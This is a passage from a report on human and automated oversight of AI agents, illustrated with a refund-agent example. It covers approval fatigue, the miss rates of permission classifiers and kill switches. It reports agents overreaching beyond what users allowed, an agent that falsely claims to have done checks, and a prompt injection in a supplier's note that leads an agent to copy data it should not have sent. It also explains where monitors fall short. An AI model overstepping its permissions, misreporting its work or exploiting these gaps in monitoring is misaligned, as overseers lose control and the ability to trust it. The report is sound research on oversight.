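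The READY calculation shows how many cases need a person, but not what kind of help the agent needs with them. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that can show this. A helper, either a person or another AI system, adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark, and records each contribution. If the agent fails alone, the helper at first only approves or rejects actions, then offers advice and preferences, and later shares the work. For the refund agent, the record might show that approvals barely improve the results, while one sentence about what counts as transport damage corrects most of the errors. The shop would then do better to add that sentence to the agent's instructions than to hire more approvers.

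A full evaluation can require running every task five times, which is expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to pass, then reducing the help if it succeeds and adding more if it fails. Using another AI system as the helper makes the test cheaper but gives weaker evidence of what a busy clerk would contribute.

They also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and setting. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, a working agent and a written case that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for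 renewal, though minor updates might get a quicker review.

A certificate of this kind could help a shop that can't test everything itself by showing, for example, that an agent reliably stops for approval when it should. But it would limit how independently the agent acts, not how often the agent is wrong, and an outside body probably wouldn't have tested the agent on the shop's own products, policies and customers. The shop would still need its own checked cases to decide how many refunds a clerk should read.

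## What people can and cannot catch as supervisors

The refund calculations so far use an assumed catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer notices. When researchers measured this rate in 2026, people supervising agents caught about 40 to 75 per cent of problems, depending on the task and what the screen showed them.

### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve 100 refunds a day, and 98 of them are fine. On the first morning, the clerk opens every order, reads the complaint and checks the warehouse record. After 40 requests, the clerk has spent hours checking and found nothing wrong, so they start to look only at the amount. After a few weeks, they click "approve" as soon as a request appears. A bad refund looks like all the others because the agent fills in the same form for it.

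Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is different because it can affect a well-rested clerk on the first request of the day.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers also reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. Gomes and McPeak, whose company Cursor sells a coding agent, observe the same among users of coding agents in general in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

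Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do; some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

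Users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of permission requests, but this figure doesn't show how carefully they check them, because even a careful user would accept most requests if most were harmless. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. One user reads everything and refuses those 10, plus 60 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. Another refuses 70 at random. Both accept 93 per cent, but the second user stops fewer than one of the 10 dangerous requests on average. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would have to report how many dangerous requests people accept.

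### What older automation did to its operators

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires practice and an up-to-date sense of what the system is doing, and an operator who rarely runs the system loses both. So as the automation improves, the remaining interventions get harder and the operator gets worse at them.

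At the shop, the agent might handle 970 routine refunds a day and leave the clerks 30 disputes. The current clerks learned to judge disputes by handling thousands of ordinary complaints, which someone hired next year won't have done.

Experiments on older systems have measured how often people miss what they are monitoring for. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulator in which an automatic system monitored the engines while they did other tasks. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the engines caught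 nearly all the failures.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested automation bias by having students monitor accurate gauges, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag events, students using it responded correctly to 59 per cent of them, while students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

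A clerk handling refunds can stop to think when a pilot often can't. Experiments with AI agents are therefore better evidence for businesses than research on pilots, though these experiments are new and mostly small.

### What reviewers need to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool and trusts the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

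Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
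| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The consequence summary may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with it than with the log, but the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

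The better displays also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters a lot when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 refunds are wrong. At the rates in the table, clerks who saw the consequence summary instead of the short description would catch about 6 more wrong refunds and reject about 57 more valid ones. Real clerks wouldn't expect half the requests to be bad, so they would probably reject fewer valid refunds than that, and they might also catch fewer wrong ones.

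*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

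The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a cited explanation, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A refund agent that lists "checked order, checked policy, checked warehouse" could reassure a clerk in the same way, even if it had checked the wrong order.

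For the third study, the researchers used what they had learned to build a new display. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A shop that tested such a display only by timing its clerks and asking whether they liked it could easily conclude that supervision had improved.

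Supervision can still help against deliberate tricks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people watch, approve or veto an agent's actions on web pages designed to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' account of the study, people avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised, but their attention narrowed and they had to make more mental effort.

### Why checking isn't the same as catching

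In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it failed one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent.

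In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five of them misread it, and another four recognised the problem but didn't manage to fix it.

One defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's running total. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed. To find the error, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

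People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had missed something. People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they missed. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the gap doesn't show that slower review would have caught the rest.

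A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Whether fewer requests lead to better decisions

The experiments described so far tested how well people judge a request or a result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how often an assistant should ask for permission. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

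One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. A second group had an automated reviewer that let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreaches. These people had far fewer requests to read but did not block more of the overreach (53.9 per cent). A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40 per cent.

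The rules failed mostly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. No real money was at stake, and with only 18 actions, the experiment was much too short to show whether fewer requests would keep people alert over weeks, which is the main reason for reducing requests.

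### How developers and scientists cope

Outside the laboratory, people limit how much attention they give to supervising agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, nearly all of them several times a week. The developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it, only occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning during a run. Intervening often didn't work, so some preferred to stop the agent and start again with a better instruction.

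Reviewing the result was the most common kind of oversight, and developers had four shortcuts for it:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Skimming works when an error is visible. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because developers rely on it most when they are least able to check its work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

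Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can inspect everything a fast agent produces. Developers also supervised more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them.

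Supervising an agent can be hard even for experts with time to do it, as in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. An audit of the agent's steps had exposed the one-fly shortcut. Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground. The lead researcher did a quick check by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

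That plot could not reveal every error. The agent might use two programming languages, one that numbers items from zero and another that numbers them from one. If it moved data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label shifted by one video frame and the plot still looked plausible. Similarly, if a refund agent matched each payment to the next customer in a list, it would pay the wrong people but the daily total would still be correct.

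Giving the agent better instructions beforehand also has drawbacks. The laboratory's scientists argued about how much of the method to spell out. If the instructions were brief, the agent had to choose the method itself and could choose badly. Writing detailed instructions meant the scientists did much of the thinking they were trying to delegate. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

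### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take Bainbridge's argument further, contending that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than people can follow, and that long use weakens the critical judgement and practical skill that supervision requires. Current products make this worse because their designers aim for smooth completion and leave the user to find the mistakes.

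They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident summary without reading it rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. Later versions may then produce plans that are even easier to approve without checking.

The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. The evidence cited on agents comes largely from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews and from self-reports such as a blog post and an anonymous Reddit thread. Most of the evidence on declining skill comes from other settings, including studies of students who used chatbots, people who wrote essays with AI while researchers measured their brain activity, and clinicians who received too many computer alerts, as well as decades of work on older automation. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and the laboratory study, so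 these three sources are less independent than they look.

The experiments on agents show that people miss a lot, but none lasted long enough to show whether the same people get worse after months of supervising. The closest evidence points weakly against such a decline. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people had used agents and how many defects they fixed, although with a sample of 36 they could easily have missed one. Long-term decline is plausible, given what happened with other machines, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for agents.

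Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

In a passage that Resilient Cyber quotes, Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action an agent takes "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

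Yan's results count somewhat against this. The people who approved every action blocked more overreach than either of the other groups, and spent only about eight seconds on each decision. But they let through four in ten overreaches during a session with 18 requests, and a programmer may face hundreds. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully approves every action may lose some protection by switching to its automated reviewer, but it is unclear how many people stay careful.

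Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to approve every action. They recommend keeping approval for decisions that need human judgement. They disagree with Anthropic mostly about what to do instead of approving everything. Anthropic's position has a gap here, because monitoring protects a company only if somebody does it, and the developers in the interviews rarely did.

### Remedies, and how well they work

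The evidence for improving approval requests is stronger than the evidence for sending fewer of them. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved far fewer unsafe actions when they could see the exact action, the original instructions and the history. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. For the refund agent, "Approve $300 refund?" could become "Pay $300 by bank transfer, which the shop cannot reverse. The warehouse has no record of the return." Sending fewer requests saves time, but Yan's results give no sign that people use that time to make better decisions.

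A system can make the clerk pause to record their own decision before it shows the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. This counters the tendency to accept a suggestion that is already on the screen. Researchers have tested such measures mainly on AI that gives advice, where they can reduce overreliance, though users may like the system less. If a shop adds a pause to all 100 daily requests, the clerk will probably start completing it out of habit, so the shop should save pauses for payments it can't reverse.

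The shop can estimate the clerk's catch rate by planting known bad refunds in the queue and counting how many the clerk catches, provided the payment system blocks any the clerk approves. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the estimate is accurate to within about 8 percentage points with 100 planted refunds, but could be off by more than 17 with 20.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three programs had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice could explain some of that rise, and alertness fades quickly after a visible failure, which suggests that an occasional test won't do much. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use the results to rate staff.

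**Breaks and rotation.** Mackworth's observers got worse within the first hour, which is a good reason not to have one clerk approve requests all afternoon. None of the experiments on agents measured the effect of breaks or moving people between tasks. Both are cheap, so a business can reasonably try them and plant errors to see whether they help.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need to know the underlying work. The shop could have each clerk decide a few claims a day without the agent. Whether this would preserve their skill at supervising it is untested, but it would keep enough trained staff to take over if the agent failed.

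**Limits on how many agents one person supervises.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to do other things while their agents ran, but Parasuraman's volunteers missed most failures under those conditions. No experiment here compares supervising one agent with supervising several, so there is no tested maximum. A shop can still calculate how many agents one person has time to review. If each agent sends 30 requests in an eight-hour day and each request takes about four minutes to review, four agents would take up about the whole day.

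| Agents per clerk | Share of the day spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 100% | Grows all day |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others. With four agents, the clerk can keep up only by reading less of each request, so the shop should stop at two or three and account for the clerk's other duties before deciding.

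### Who takes the blame

Suppose the clerk supervising four agents approves a $900 refund to a fraudster. The screen showed an order number and an amount, and the clerk had no way to see that the same customer had made six other claims that week. The shop expected each approval to take a few seconds. The record shows that the clerk approved the payment.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

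Approval prompts make this easy to do by accident. They record who made each decision and when, which looks like accountability, but they don't record whether that person could have known better. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran. The developer could review the agent's code but couldn't fix the cause of its mistakes.

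Passi and Singh want companies to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and to give those people the time and training to do it. Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors shouldn't benefit from the output they approve or have to meet a target that rewards speed. For the clerk, that would mean being able to hold the $900 refund, see the customer's other claims and take ten minutes to decide without falling behind. If the shop won't pay for that, it has chosen to accept some bad refunds, and whoever made that choice is responsible for them.

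## Automated checks, monitoring and stopping an agent

A person who gets 100 approval requests a day soon stops reading them properly. Companies that sell coding agents have responded by sending most of these requests to an automated reviewer. A person sees only the few requests that the reviewer refuses and the agent can't work around.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Nearly every action other than reading files and editing the project first goes to a classifier, a model that only decides whether to allow or block actions. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

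The second look removes most false alarms, but it also allows some bad actions that the quick check would have blocked. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of them, while the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the quick check missed 6.6 per cent and the two steps together missed 17 per cent, or about nine actions.

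The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check some facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

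When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, the software ended the run at that point if nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, an unattended agent now keeps working, though the refused action is still blocked. A company that relied on the old behaviour to stop a stuck agent overnight now has to set its own limit. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep going instead of asking clarifying questions, so people have fewer chances to redirect it.

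### How far to trust the error rates

With only 52 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so they would probably catch the mistake if they reviewed the action carefully. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

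Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, much larger test. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so people may do better when guarding their own work. Still, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using them as a second check would have added very little.

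Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. A model graded the sessions. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

Automated reviewers do much worse when the danger depends on an unwritten rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests deliberately left some limits unstated, such as whose files the agent could delete. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that broke these limits, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84. Stronger models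 didn't reliably help.

The researchers then added one statement of the limits to each request and submitted the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents started over with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions. So if the shop wants no refunds on clearance items, writing this down once helps both the agent and its reviewer.

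The samples were small, and the verdicts varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16. People also disagree about what counts as overreach. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an office agent had permission for each of 106 changes. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, so some errors in any such test are arguable.

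### Other automated reviewers

Cursor's coding agent has a similar feature called auto-review. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on an approved list run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox if they can, and a small model judges the rest. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this model can open files before it decides, for example to read a script the agent is trying to run.

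Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer model blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it examines. The agent often finds another way, and only about 7 per cent of conversations are interrupted at all. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40 per cent of actions blocked. These figures don't measure how well the reviewer catches bad actions, since one that blocked actions at random could have the same block rate, and Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of staff sessions plus invented dangerous cases. They ran cases repeatedly and tightened the instructions if the verdict kept changing.

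OpenAI's version for Codex reviews an action only when it would take the agent outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

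| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions, wrongly | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Missed | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions; 11% of 1,053 planted commands | 9.7% of invented overreaching actions | Not given |
| When a person gets involved | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | 3 times in 10,000 actions | In about 7% of conversations |

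A buyer can't use this table to rank the products, because each company measured different actions in a different way.

Similar checks are now available for agents that do office work. UiPath's *September 2026* release notes describe a preview feature in which a model checks a business agent's prompts and responses against rules that the customer writes in plain language. The shop could write "never promise compensation for a late delivery," for example. Each check requires an extra model call.

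### Is an agent checked only by another model supervised?

An automated reviewer checks requests more consistently than a clerk over a long day. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat. An automated reviewer is also fast enough to check every payment before it goes out, at any hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

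Separating the reviewer from the main agent also helps. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

The main technical objection is that two models may make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors when models graded work against a rubric, even between models of different kinds.

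A second check can lose much of its benefit if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong and the reviewer misses 17 per cent of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, three or four wrong refunds are paid. If half the wrong refunds come from a badly worded policy that the reviewer misreads in the same way, about 12 are paid. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because it would read the same policy.

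Giving the reviewer different information may help more. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the problem in 74 per cent of their failed runs by reading evidence the agents had ignored, but they didn't rerun the tasks to test this. Yang and colleagues tested something similar, using a standard checking procedure with clear rules. Reviewers missed 60 per cent of forbidden job cancellations when they saw only the commands, and 4 per cent when they also saw the results of the agent's earlier searches. But such results can contain hostile text, so Anthropic hides them from its classifier. The shop could avoid most of this trade-off by having the reviewer look up the warehouse record directly instead of relying on text the customer wrote.

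A log entry that reads "approved by reviewer" doesn't show which person answers for a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to *Joint agency AI guidance*, a commentary on it, the guidance also says that the people who design and run a system should decide when it needs human approval. At the shop, that would mean naming the manager who wrote the reviewer's rules and decided to rely on the reviewer.

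A second model can't provide supervision, however accurate it is, because the working test is whether a person can change the outcome in time. If the reviewing model allows a $180 refund by bank transfer and no clerk sees it, the refund is unsupervised. If the model stops a $900 refund and a clerk has to decide, the refund is under minimal supervision. Refunds that the model allows are also under minimal supervision if a clerk checks a sample of them while the shop can still cancel them.

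Judging by Anthropic's figures, an agent with no supervisor but a good AI reviewer could well do less damage than one whose supervisor approves everything without reading it. The AI reviewer can check every payment against written rules, but a clerk is better suited to noticing that a rule is missing.

### What a useful log records

A person who intervenes after an agent has acted needs to know what happened. A log of the agent's messages isn't enough, because an agent can report that it checked the warehouse when it didn't. For each refund, the shop's log should let a clerk answer five questions.

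| What the log records | What the clerk can find out |
|---|---|
| The amount, account and claim number sent to the bank | Did the right customer get the right sum? |
| The warehouse record and policy clause that the agent retrieved | Did it have good grounds? |
| The model version and the instructions in force | Which other refunds could have the same fault? |
| The reviewer's verdict, and the name of any person who approved | Who had a chance to stop it? |
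| The bank's confirmation that the money has left | Is there still time to cancel? |

Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which outside effects have already happened. They also found that in 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter cut off the main agent and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A log should therefore identify which part of the system produced each result.

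A log can mislead even when it correctly names the agent that took an action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an intruder who acts through an AI purchasing agent. The records look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's name, which delays detection. The log needs to show who or what prompted each action, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit or delete the log.

### How an alert reaches a person

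People don't read logs all day, so they need alerts when something in a log needs their attention. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list, where the user can approve a retry. Trębacz and colleagues instead monitor totals, such as how often the reviewer refuses an action and how often users override it. A sudden change in a total can reveal a fault that looks harmless in any single case.

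Too many alerts would bring back approval fatigue. Suppose a reviewer with auto mode's error rates checks 1,000 payments a day for fraud, and one is fraudulent. It would stop about four honest payments and usually the fraudulent one, and a clerk can easily check five cases. With only the quick first check, it would stop about 85 honest payments, which would take a clerk nearly six hours to check at four minutes each.

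The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to an alert. In the forum thread *Cursor often stuck after git-commit*, a user's agent waited for an approval that nobody gave and then hung for about eight minutes, because terminal commands had no time limit for approvals. A refund agent could set aside the claim awaiting approval and continue with others while the alert goes to a second person.

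### Racing a faulty refund agent

The damage from a fast fault depends on how quickly the agent acts and how slowly people respond:

**wrong refunds = refunds per minute × (minutes to the alert + minutes until someone reads it + minutes to stop)**

Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay old claims again, at 10 a minute and $60 each. The payment system raises an alert when it has paid 30 refunds within ten minutes, compared with the usual seven, so the alert comes after three minutes. A clerk reads it 12 minutes later and needs another five to understand it and stop the payments.

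| Arrangement | Minutes until payments stop | Wrong refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk is on duty | 20 | 200 | $12,000 |
| The fault starts at midnight and nobody is on duty, but the shop caps refunds at $80,000 a day | 133 | 1,333 | About $80,000 |
| The payment system pauses itself when it raises the alert | 3 | 30 | $1,800 |

Without the cap, the agent would have paid out about $288,000 by the time a clerk arrived at eight in the morning.

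In the first row, most of the delay is the 12 minutes before the clerk reads the alert. Cutting that to two minutes would save the shop $6,000, whereas cutting the time to stop the agent from five minutes to one would save $2,400. An automatic pause avoids both delays. It will sometimes stop valid refunds during a busy spell, but those customers only have to wait until a clerk has reviewed their refunds.

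The clerk can still cancel the first 200 refunds if they were issued as frozen credit. If they were instant bank transfers, the clerk is supervising the run as a whole, but not the refunds already sent.

A rate alarm catches only errors that repeat quickly. An agent that wrongly refunds 50 pairs of worn shoes a day makes about one bad refund every half hour, which would never set off the alarm, so the shop still needs a clerk to check a sample of refunds.

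### What an off switch leaves half done

Stopping an agent takes more than closing a program. If the shop shuts down the agent, payments already in the bank's queue still go out, and helper agents it started may keep running. Blocking refunds in the payment system stops the money, but the agent may keep emailing customers that their refund is on its way.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials stops more at once, and *Joint agency AI guidance* recommends being able to do this immediately in every system the agent can enter. It works only if those systems check the credentials each time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some check permissions only at startup and then keep using that result. Older versions of Claude Code had a similar limitation. If an administrator switched off auto mode, sessions already using it stayed in it until they ended. In newer versions, sessions leave auto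 mode once the setting reaches them.

A stop button can also fail. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that they found no working way to stop a command in progress and that a message asking the agent to stop only blocked the screen. This is one complaint, but it is a good reason to test the button while the agent is busy.

Even a clean stop can leave a job unfinished. Suppose the agent is stopped after it refunds the cracked grinder but before it marks the claim as paid. When it restarts, it finds the claim still open and pays again. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored from a saved point can repeat payments like this. Ordinary software prevents this by giving a request and any retry the same reference number, so that the payment system can discard the duplicate. An agent rewrites its request each time, so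 a reference number based on the request's content may not match. The shop can instead base the reference number on the claim number and have the payment system reject a second refund for the same claim.

Returning agents to an earlier point often doesn't fix the cause either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have made the same mistake again. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next step but kept the false belief that caused the error. These runs didn't involve payments, which are harder to put right because restoring an agent's memory doesn't return the money.

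It makes sense for the shop to block payments first, then stop the agent and withdraw its credentials. A clerk can use the bank's records to find which claims have been paid, cancel any credit that is still frozen, and write to customers who received a wrong email. Before restarting the agent, someone has to correct the instruction or update that caused the fault and replay the affected claims with payments switched off.

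## What happens when agents run without supervision

The faulty refund agent does the most damage at night, when nobody is on duty to stop it. Even so, some companies want to run agents with nobody on duty at any hour, partly to save on wages.

### The case for leaving people out

The most practical argument for running agents without supervision is volume. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference in June 2026 that the company already handles trillions of transactions, and that agents dealing directly with other agents make the work far too large for traditional methods. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes him as saying, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." Even checking only one in a million of a trillion transactions, at four minutes each, would keep about 37 people busy for a year.

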